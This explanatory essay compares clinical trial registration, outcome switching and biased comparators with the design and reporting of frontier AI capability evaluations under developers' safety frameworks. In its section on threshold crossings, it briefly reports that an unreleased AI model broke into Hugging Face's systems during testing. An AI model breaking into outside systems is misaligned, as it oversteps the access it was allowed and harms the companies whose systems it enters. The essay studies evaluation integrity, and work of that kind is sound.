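# Clinical trial registration as a model for preregistering frontier AI evaluations

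## Drug trials, AI capability tests and the problem of choosing after the results

Clinical trial registration means recording a medical trial's main design features in a public, time-stamped registry, ideally before the first participant enrols. It is meant to stop the trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, from deciding what the trial was meant to test after seeing the results. Over the past two decades, laws and journal policies have made registration routine in drug development.

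The companies that build the most capable AI systems are in a position somewhat like a drug sponsor's. Several of them test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and have published the safeguards they intend to apply if a model has such abilities. They mostly design, run and report these tests themselves.

### How a randomised trial works

Velatrine is a migraine drug invented for this example. Its maker recruits 400 participants, all adults who have at least four migraines a month, and a computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 200. One group takes velatrine for three months. The other takes the comparator, which is whatever the drug is tested against. Here the comparator is a placebo, a pill that looks the same but contains no drug, though the maker could have chosen a migraine drug already on the market. Because the assignment is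 random, people with mild migraines and people with severe ones should each be split roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the drug.

Participants keep a diary of their migraine days, the severity of the pain, the painkillers they take and the days of work they miss. The maker has to name one of these as the primary outcome, the measurement on which the trial's main conclusion rests. Suppose velatrine's primary outcome is the change in the number of migraine days from the month before treatment to the third month on the pills.

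The protocol describes in full how the researchers will run the trial, including who may join, what dose they will get, what the researchers will measure and when, and who will know which pill a patient is taking (ideally neither the patient nor the doctor). The analysis plan sets out how the researchers will compute the results, which data they will exclude and what result leads to what conclusion.

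The choices in an analysis plan can change a trial's result. Suppose 40 of the people on velatrine quit because it makes them sick. The analysts can keep those 40 in the comparison or drop them. If they drop them, the velatrine group shrinks to the people who could tolerate the drug, who may well be the people it helped. Either choice is defensible, since keeping the quitters estimates the effect of prescribing velatrine, while dropping them attempts to estimate the effect of actually taking it.

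### Registration, preregistration and registered reports

Registration puts only part of this on the public record. The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. An entry there would show velatrine's sponsor, the comparator, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome, but often no detailed analysis plan. So the maker could register on time, keep its primary outcome, and still decide how to handle the 40 quitters after looking at the data.

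Preregistration in the wider sense means recording a study's questions, methods and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before the data exist. Psychologists who preregister typically post a document on a public website that specifies the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical tests. Researchers may still depart from the registered plan if they disclose and explain the change, known as a deviation. Readers can then use the dated record to judge whether the change helped the result.

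With a registered report, researchers also submit the plan to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, so long as the researchers carry out the plan properly. Reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan they approved. This removes much of the reward for a striking result and lets reviewers point out flaws while there is still time to fix them. Trial registries don't review plans in this way, so researchers can register a poorly chosen primary outcome without anyone challenging it.

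### What a capability test decides

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking measured capabilities to required safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the term "if-then commitments" in a 2025 call for research proposals for promises like these, in which a company takes a certain precaution if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what a company should do if a model has a given capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

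These policies began as voluntary, and the developers still write them, but they now carry some legal weight. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

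The "if" in the conditional is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Broadly, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

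These thresholds are described in words rather than set as scores. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Those tools are the comparator, and the velatrine trial had one too. To measure whether a model meets this description, somebody has to turn it into a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from how it tends to behave. OpenAI's own team develops or adopts the company's evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the framework does not go into what these evaluations contain.

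The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do this. The least demanding is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A developer can also test for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The most demanding is to simulate a large part of the threat, for instance by giving novices a sequence of tasks, with and without access to the model, and measuring how much the model helps. This is called an uplift study, and its design resembles that of the velatrine trial, with a model in place of the drug.

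Developers choose among these methods for each model. They would usually start with the comparison that takes less work and go further only if it doesn't settle the matter, although the Forum notes that the process is often looser in practice. This flexibility is reasonable because an uplift study takes far more time and labour than a benchmark. The Forum also advises some separation between the people who assess a model and the people who build it.

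The results then go to the company's leaders. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, other staff review it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final determination. Anthropic requires outside review in some circumstances, chiefly when a report covers very capable models and the public version leaves out a lot. But those reviewers receive a written report after the company has chosen its tests and seen the results.

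### What a crossing costs the developer

Drug makers want their trials to succeed because a failed trial can end a drug's development. For an AI developer, the damaging result is a model that proves too capable. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

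Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

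The threshold was not the only reason OpenAI gave for slowing down. It also cited a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The published accounts don't show how much each contributed to the slowdown. Still, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that it would limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

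The size of the incentive depends on what a framework requires when a model crosses a threshold, and companies can change those requirements. Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI recounts, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. OpenAI announced in August that it was also rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that can change the consequences has less reason to bend the test, but that is not reassuring.

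Developers do not always reach the convenient conclusion. OpenAI itself reached the verdict on Astra. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. An Anthropic assessment dated a day earlier had found that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the two findings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and judged that both could be true. A company may even benefit from announcing that a model has crossed a threshold, since defenders will want to use a model that is dangerously good at finding security flaws. Outsiders hear about the crossings a company declares, but there would be no announcement if a company persuaded itself that a threshold had not been crossed.

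### Choosing after the results

Suppose velatrine does nothing, but each measurement has a 5% chance of making it look effective by luck. If the maker has committed to a single primary outcome, the risk of a false success is 5%. If the maker measures five unrelated things and can headline whichever came out best, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty measurements, it is 64%.

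Real measurements are correlated (people with fewer migraines take fewer painkillers), so the true figures would be lower. But five measurements, three possible time points and two ways of handling data from people who quit already make thirty possible analyses, and a competent statistician could defend most of them.

This can go wrong without anyone lying or even noticing. Each of the thirty analyses is a real calculation on real data. A researcher who sees that migraine days barely changed while painkiller use fell will start to think of reasons why painkiller use was the better measure. Those reasons may be good, but she probably would not have looked for them if migraine days had fallen.

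An AI evaluation leaves at least as much room as a drug trial for choosing after the results. Open Philanthropy counts the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting as parts of an evaluation, and each requires decisions on which reasonable people differ. The temptation is usually to find no effect, whereas in a drug trial it is usually to find one.

OpenAI made a harmless decision of this kind midway through testing Astra. Its testers ran the model on an existing benchmark for writing software exploits, worried that the problems might have leaked into the model's training data, and built a new set from recently disclosed flaws. This was sound practice, and OpenAI went on to declare the threshold crossed. But a developer that disliked a high score could do the same thing and give the same reason. Readers have little chance of telling the two cases apart unless the developer has a dated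 record of the conditions under which it would discard a benchmark.

Evaluations also rely increasingly on judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February, when explaining why it had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below an AI research threshold, that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its policy of the same month, it also maintained that it could not yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. If that is right, a binding plan may be hardest to write for the models where it would matter most.

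Regulators and medical journals dealt with this problem in drug trials by requiring sponsors to record their main choices publicly, with a date, in advance. Should AI developers likewise commit to their evaluation protocols and analysis plans before they test a model, so that they cannot afterwards choose a test that keeps it below a threshold? Does experience with drug trials give reason to think that this would work?

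## Selective outcome reporting in drug trials

Suppose a trial of velatrine, a migraine drug, measures migraine days as its primary outcome. They fall about as much on placebo as on the drug, but the people on velatrine take noticeably fewer painkillers. The maker publishes an article that reports only the painkiller result. Every figure in it is correct, but a doctor who reads it will think the trial succeeded.

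Selective outcome reporting means publishing some of a trial's measured outcomes and omitting or relabelling others according to their results. Suppose the protocol for a migraine drug trial names migraine days in the third month as the primary outcome and painkiller use as a secondary outcome (a supporting measurement). If the result for migraine days is disappointing, the drug's maker can omit it from the article, or demote it to a secondary outcome and mention it on a later page. The maker can promote painkiller use to primary, or add an outcome that the protocol never mentioned, such as the share of patients whose pain scores halved. It can also keep migraine days as the primary outcome but report the second month instead of the third because the gap between the groups happened to be wider then. These changes tend to occur together, since a new primary outcome means the old one must be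 demoted or dropped.

Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, traced biased reporting to two decisions that researchers make after seeing the data: whether to publish the trial, and which analyses and results to include. Shelving the whole velatrine trial because the drug failed would be publication bias. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the wanted result. Velatrine's maker would be p-hacking if it kept migraine days as the outcome but excluded the 40 people who quit so that velatrine beat placebo. In practice, p-hacking and selective outcome reporting can overlap, and someone who searches through both outcomes and analyses is doing both. Scientific fraud usually means inventing or altering data. Selective outcome reporting requires no false numbers, although a sponsor that does it knowingly is still misleading its readers.

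### How many outcomes it takes

Researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5% level if, when the drug does nothing, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. If a trial tests a useless drug on five independent outcomes, it has a 23% chance of at least one significant result. That chance rises to about 40% with ten outcomes (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% with twenty.

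The more strongly the outcomes are correlated, the lower these figures are. If the ten outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one measurement and the risk would be 5%. Assuming normally distributed test statistics, the chance of at least one significant result is about 29% if every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, and about 17% if every pair has a correlation of 0.8, which is still more than three times the risk with a single outcome.

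Statisticians can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each outcome. With ten outcomes, requiring each to reach the 0.5% level instead of the 5% level keeps the overall risk of a false success at or below 5%. But readers can only make this correction if they know there were ten outcomes, and if the article mentions three, they will correct for only three.

### The Danish protocols

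Measuring how often researchers report outcomes selectively requires a list of the outcomes they planned to measure. Ethics committees have such lists because they review protocols before trials begin. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) identified 274 protocols for randomised trials from 1994 and 1995 in the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, Denmark. Of these trials, 172 never began, never finished or never led to a published article. The team compared the protocols for the other 102 trials with the 122 resulting articles.

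They counted 3,736 outcomes, with a median of 27 per trial. (With 27 independent outcomes, a useless drug has a 75% chance of at least one statistically significant result.) They treated an outcome as fully reported if the articles gave enough data for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. In the median trial, half of the outcomes for benefit and 65% of the outcomes for harm were not fully reported.

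Incomplete reporting was associated with the results, which suggests it was more than sloppiness. The odds that researchers would fully report a benefit outcome were 2.4 times as high if it was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). For example, the ratio would be 2.4 if they fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the rest. For harms the ratio was 4.7, though this estimate came from only 18 trials and has a wide interval (1.8 to 12).

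Chan and colleagues could identify a primary outcome, in the protocol or the articles, for 82 trials. In 51 of these (62%), the researchers had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. In 26 trials they had demoted a primary outcome, and in 20 they had omitted one. They had promoted a non-primary outcome to primary in 12 trials, and in 11 they had presented a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. None of the articles acknowledged that the protocol had changed.

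The 62% counts every trial whose primary outcome changed, whatever the reason, so it can't be read as the share of trials in which researchers hid a failure. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14. In 11 trials they went both ways, and in the last 10 the team couldn't tell. Some of the 14 may still have suited the researchers, because a significant result can mean that a drug causes harm or that the rival treatment works better. Some protocols had never named a primary outcome, so the "change" recorded for those trials was partly a drafting failure. The odds ratios are better evidence that results influenced reporting. The 62% mainly shows that researchers often didn't keep to a primary outcome they had named in a private file.

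Asking the researchers would not have revealed much of this. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 initially denied having any unreported outcomes, and the documents contradicted all 42. Researchers gave reasons for leaving out benefit outcomes in 23 trials, citing a lack of statistical significance, a shortage of journal space and a lack of clinical importance in seven trials each. The team found no association between the size of the bias and who had funded the trial, so drug companies may not have been worse than other funders.

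### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The Danish files contained plans but no results, so if researchers had left an outcome out of their articles, Chan and colleagues usually could not learn how it had turned out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds both plans and results. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, and the protocol must specify how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company must later report the results obtained by those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves.

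*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with any matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive on their primary outcomes, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 3 were published as negative and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) were presented as positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

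The 22 missing trials reflect publication bias, though Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted them or journals had rejected them. Selective outcome reporting accounts for the 11 apparent successes. In each of those trials, the drug failed on its primary outcome, but the published article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the failed primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

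The team then estimated how much missing trials and selective reporting exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used the effect size, which is the gap between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For the published trials alone, the effect size in the FDA's data was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from the missing trials and 0.04 from the way authors reported the published ones.

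One weakness is that few of the articles labelled a primary outcome, so the team used the first comparison between drug and placebo in the results. That is a fair guide to what a busy doctor would take away, but it reflects what the article emphasized rather than an explicit statement of the trial's purpose.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table shows the 30 trials of these drugs alongside the 74 older trials.

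| FDA's judgement and what readers saw | Older drugs (74 trials) | Newer drugs (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Positive, not published | 1 | 0 |
| Not positive, published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Not positive, published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not positive, not published | 22 | 6 |

The share of unsuccessful trials that readers could recognise as such rose from about a tenth to almost half. The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it vanished when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. This apparent improvement rests on only 15 unsuccessful trials, and five of the six unpublished ones tested a single drug, vilazodone. Registration had become compulsory in the meantime, but Turner and colleagues thought that lawsuits and publicity might have brought substantial improvement anyway.

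The two newer failed trials that were reported as a success both tested desvenlafaxine. A single article pooled them and used a different method from the planned one to handle patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result significant. The abstract reported that result, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. This is closer to p-hacking than to outcome switching, because the analysis changed rather than the outcome.

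Disputes over how trial results are reported continue. In November 2026, Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal had published an antidepressant trial as positive after the FDA had judged it negative.

### Study 329

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents in a trial called Study 329. It randomly assigned 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. The protocol specified two primary outcomes and six secondary outcomes. One primary outcome was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression that runs from 0 to 52. The other was the proportion of patients who responded, meaning that their score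 had at least halved or had fallen to 8 or below.

In 2001 Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective in adolescents with depression. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to the company's own protocol and concluded that paroxetine was neither. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant and was well short of the 4 points the protocol treated as clinically meaningful. About 67% of patients responded on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, but neither this difference nor that on any secondary outcome the team could analyse was significant.

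The success reported in the 2001 article came from four variables that had never been in the protocol. The company's internal report on the trial contained tests of 28 variables, each for two drugs against placebo and in two versions of the dataset, or 112 comparisons in all. Keller and colleagues listed eight variables, and only the four added ones had significant results. They did not correct for multiple outcomes or acknowledge that the four were additions.

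Selective reporting can change a trial's conclusion without anyone falsifying an efficacy score. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their own efficacy analyses and those in the company's report. The two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same numbers because only Le Noury's team kept to the planned outcomes.

For harms, by contrast, the classification of events had changed what readers saw. Keller and colleagues had reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 5 patients on paroxetine, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". The company's report documented 7 such patients. The reanalysis found 11, against 2 on placebo, after the team returned to the original descriptions of events and included the period when patients were tapering off the drug. This part involved more judgement, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that coding the cases differently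 would give different figures. They also acknowledged that doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together. They coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and made their data available to others.

GSK rejected the criticism and maintained that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors. The article has not been retracted. The journal attached its first warning in September 2025, when other papers had already cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026, a judge dismissed a suit to force a retraction while the journal's own review was still under way, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

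In all three cases, researchers caught the problem because they could compare the article with a plan written before the results. The Danish team had ethics committee files, Turner's team had FDA reviews, and Le Noury's had the protocol, the company's report and the patient-level data. Even with these, Le Noury's team examined the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, because GSK supplied the patient records, about 77,000 pages, through an awkward remote desktop.

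*A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2018) covers 37 studies that made such comparisons. Fifteen used public registry entries as the earlier document, and others used grant applications or internal company papers. The studies found inconsistent outcomes in 14% to 100% of trials. An average would not mean much, because the range is so wide and there is no agreed way to measure inconsistency.

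### An outcome changed for a good reason

Halfway through the velatrine trial, before anyone has seen which group is doing better, independent researchers show that patients often forget to record mild migraines. The drug's maker changes the trial's primary outcome to days with moderate or severe migraine, files a dated amendment and explains the change in its article. Is this selective outcome reporting?

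The amendment to velatrine's protocol was a legitimate deviation rather than selective reporting, because the maker had no results to select by. Chan and colleagues accepted that researchers may have to drop a primary outcome if they run into practical obstacles to measuring it or if new evidence shows that the measure is unreliable. They compared articles with the latest version of each protocol, so they would not have counted velatrine's amendment as a discrepancy. If the maker had made the same change for the same reason but never filed it, they would have counted it, and nobody comparing the article with the protocol could have told it apart from a cover-up.

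They also warned that any change after recruitment begins leaves room for bias. For example, velatrine makes some patients nauseous, so their doctors may guess who is taking it and form an impression of whether it works. A change is more credible if it was made early and for a good reason, but someone may still have had some idea of the results.

The company said it made two changes to Study 329 while still blind to the results. One was to cut the recruitment target from 300 patients to 275. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers checked the scores of 189 patients without revealing who was taking what. The scores varied less than expected, so a smaller trial could detect the same difference. The company recorded the cut as an amendment in 1996, and Le Noury and colleagues accepted it.

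The other change was to add the four outcomes that came out significant. According to the company's report, they belonged to an "analysis plan" drawn up about two months before the researchers learned who had taken which drug. Even if that is true, adding them was a deviation from the protocol that the authors did not disclose, and testing 28 variables would still have required a correction for multiple comparisons. The report did not include the plan, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for it without success. A dated copy held outside the company would have shown whether the outcomes were chosen before the researchers saw who had taken which drug.

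## Choosing a comparator that favours the product

A trial can mislead doctors even if it keeps to its registered primary outcome, follows its analysis plan and reports every number correctly. Its result depends on what the sponsor tests the drug against, just as the result of an AI uplift study depends on what help the people without the model have.

### One rival at three doses

Suppose the maker of velatrine, a fictional migraine drug, wants to show that it is better than caldrexin, a fictional drug that doctors already prescribe. Velatrine prevents 3 migraine days a month, and 10% of patients stop taking it because of side effects. Caldrexin at its usual dose of 100 mg prevents 4 days, and the same share of patients stop taking it. A fair trial would show that caldrexin is better. But velatrine's maker is running the trial, so it chooses the dose of caldrexin.

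| Dose of caldrexin | Migraine days prevented per month | Patients who quit over side effects | What velatrine's maker can advertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 2 | 5% | Velatrine prevents more migraines |
| 100 mg | 4 | 10% | Nothing |
| 200 mg | 4 | 30% | Velatrine is easier to tolerate |

The maker names migraine days as the primary outcome if it picks 50 mg, or the share of patients who quit if it picks 200 mg. Either way, it can register the trial before anyone enrols and leave the entry unchanged. Only readers who know the right dose of caldrexin will see the problem.

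Something like this happened with risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia. Studies in the mid-1990s found that it worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems, such as tremor and stiffness, without helping more. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. Risperidone's manufacturer had used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Competing manufacturers consistently used higher doses, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. The earliest trials probably began before the evidence on dosing was available, but later ones could have used it. By contrast, trials often used too low a dose of olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Several capped it at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered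 the most effective.

### Other ways to weaken the competition

A sponsor can also withhold an effective treatment from the control group, the patients who don't get the new drug. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese trial in HER2-positive breast cancer, which can be treated with drugs that target the HER2 protein. The control group received a chemotherapy drug and a placebo, although a 2015 Chinese guideline already listed HER2-targeting treatment as preferred. If patients on the new drug did better, doctors would learn only that it was better than chemotherapy alone, a treatment they were already advised not to rely on.

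A trial can also favour the product by giving the rival drug in a form that barely reaches the bloodstream. Johansen and Gotzsche (1999), in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, set out to pool trials comparing fluconazole, then a new antifungal drug from Pfizer, with the older amphotericin B. The patients had cancer and too few white blood cells to fight off infections. Most of those assigned to amphotericin B (79%) took it by mouth, even though the gut absorbs it poorly and oral use was not an established treatment. In trials that compared amphotericin B with placebo, by contrast, 86% of patients received it intravenously.

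Three large trials, with 43% of the patients, were also flawed because they combined the results for amphotericin B with those for nystatin, a drug known to be ineffective in these patients. If 10% of patients on amphotericin B caught an infection and 20% of an equally large group on nystatin did, the combined rate would be 15%, and a new drug with a rate of 12% would appear to beat both. Johansen and Gotzsche asked the trials' authors and the manufacturer for information to clear up these problems, but did not get it.

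Across 13 trials, fluconazole had about the same effect as amphotericin B, which was mostly given orally. The handicap did not make fluconazole look superior, but it made the result nearly useless to a doctor choosing between fluconazole and intravenous amphotericin B. Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole*, reported similar problems in two pivotal trials of the company's next antifungal.

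Sometimes the comparator is out of date. Glaus, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs*, describe a trial in which the sponsor tested a two-drug combination for melanoma, encorafenib with binimetinib, against a single drug, vemurafenib. Germany's Federal Joint Committee, a public body that decides what each new drug should be compared with, held that previously untreated patients in the control group should have received a two-drug combination.

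The choice of patients can also favour the product. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when companies began testing several newer antipsychotics against it. Some people who joined those trials may already have taken risperidone without benefit. A trial with many such patients would make risperidone look less effective than it is. Heres and colleagues found that published reports seldom made clear whether the researchers had excluded such patients.

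### How often the sponsor's drug wins

*A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon et al., 1994) examined arthritis trials published between 1987 and 1990. Reviewers read each article's interpretation of its results without knowing which company was involved. In the 56 trials linked to a manufacturer, the articles described that manufacturer's drug as better than the comparison drug in 16, comparable in 40 and worse in none. When an article described one drug as less toxic, it was the manufacturer's drug in 19 of 22 cases, but the data supported the claim in only 12 of the 22.

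Rochon and colleagues found too few independent trials to make a comparison, and they could examine only trials published in journals. The published record would look much the same if companies had withheld their unsuccessful trials.

Heres and colleagues took the abstracts of 30 company-funded antipsychotic trials, masked the names and doses of the drugs, and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them, so those conclusions can't all be right. Unpublished failures may explain part of this pattern.

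This result does not isolate the effect of the comparator, because the doctors rated abstracts and so were also responding to selective reporting and flattering wording. Heres and colleagues called their list of biases speculative, since proving that a suspect feature mattered would require rerunning the trial without it. They thought most of the problems were subtle and did not see an intention to mislead.

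The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, although Lundh and colleagues rated that evidence as low quality.

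Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were no different from others in how well researchers had randomised patients, kept track of them or reported the planned outcomes, and were more often properly blinded. They concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checklists could not explain. Unfair comparators could explain it, because a trial can randomise and blind its patients properly and still give the comparison group the wrong dose. But the review did not test that explanation, and sponsored trials may also do better because companies are good at picking drugs that work.

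### Control arms in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have measured the problem more directly by checking each control group's treatment against the guidelines of the time. Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad (2019), in *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, examined 95 cancer drug approvals that the FDA based on randomised trials between 2013 and mid-2018. They judged each control by the standard of care a year before the trial began enrolling, so they did not blame sponsors for failing to predict later advances. Sixteen approvals (17%) rested on trials with a suboptimal control.

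*Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals* (Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad, 2020), a follow-up, also covered new uses of drugs already on the market. It found suboptimal controls in 31 of 122 trials (25%). In 22 of these, the control treatment was known or likely to be inferior to an available alternative, or the trial ruled out a combination. In the other nine, the sponsor let doctors choose the control treatment but kept a suitable option off the list. One of the 31 approvals was later reversed after another trial failed to show that the drug was better than the control.

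More recent studies have used a stricter standard, the Federal Joint Committee's published decisions. Glaus, Meier and colleagues found that, by this standard, sponsors had used an inappropriate comparator for at least one group of patients in 35 of 110 FDA-approved uses of cancer drugs (32%). Glaus, Herrle and colleagues extended the analysis to all kinds of drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* (November 2026). Of 321 approved uses, 58% had an appropriate comparator for at least one group of patients. For cancer drugs the figure was 52%.

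The overall share fell from 78% for approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024, partly because more approvals rested on trials with no control group. Some of the "inappropriate" comparators were probably reasonable at the time, because the Committee judges a drug after its trials end, when the standard of care may have changed. Experts in another country might also have chosen different comparators. The decline is still large, and the figures are generous because they require only one properly tested group. Only 36% of the approved uses had an appropriate comparator for every group.

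Two studies found that trials with weak comparators were more often positive, but neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found published results for 12 Chinese cancer trials with suboptimal controls, and all 12 were positive, as were 78 of 93 trials (84%) with better controls. Rossi, Aimar and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the adequacy of control arms in oncology randomised clinical trials*, examined 387 trials and found controls that were suboptimal from the start in 8.1% of the positive trials and 4.0% of the others. These studies show that weak control groups are common, but they are less informative about how many approved drugs would have failed against better controls.

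### The sponsors' side

Regulators sometimes want a placebo group even when effective treatments exist. If patients on velatrine and caldrexin both have three fewer migraine days, the two drugs may both have worked, or the patients may have improved on their own. A trial meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one has the same weakness. Sponsors can address this by including both a placebo and an established drug, as in Study 329, but this requires more patients and still leaves some of them without treatment.

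Sponsors also have to choose a comparator years before the results arrive. Rossi and colleagues found 43 trials with suboptimal controls, but 19 had started with a good control that became outdated while patients were still enrolling. Standard treatment also differs between countries. Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi Regional Clinical Trials Addressing Standard of Care Variability*, written by a group that included FDA and company experts, advised sponsors to balance scientific rigour and ethics against what is feasible worldwide, while avoiding comparators inferior to treatments with proven benefit. But regional differences seem to explain only a minority of cases. Hilal and colleagues attributed just 3 of the 31 weak controls they found to a treatment being easier to obtain outside the United States.

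Companies can reasonably argue that their drugs win often because large trials are expensive, and a company will usually run one only if earlier studies suggest that its drug will succeed. This could also explain some of the contradictions between antipsychotic trials, because one drug may control symptoms better while another causes less weight gain, and each company will test what its own drug is good at. But patients should join a randomised trial only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better for them. Heres and colleagues questioned whether a company should run a trial on weight gain if it already knows that its own drug has little effect on weight and that the rival drug is very likely to cause weight gain.

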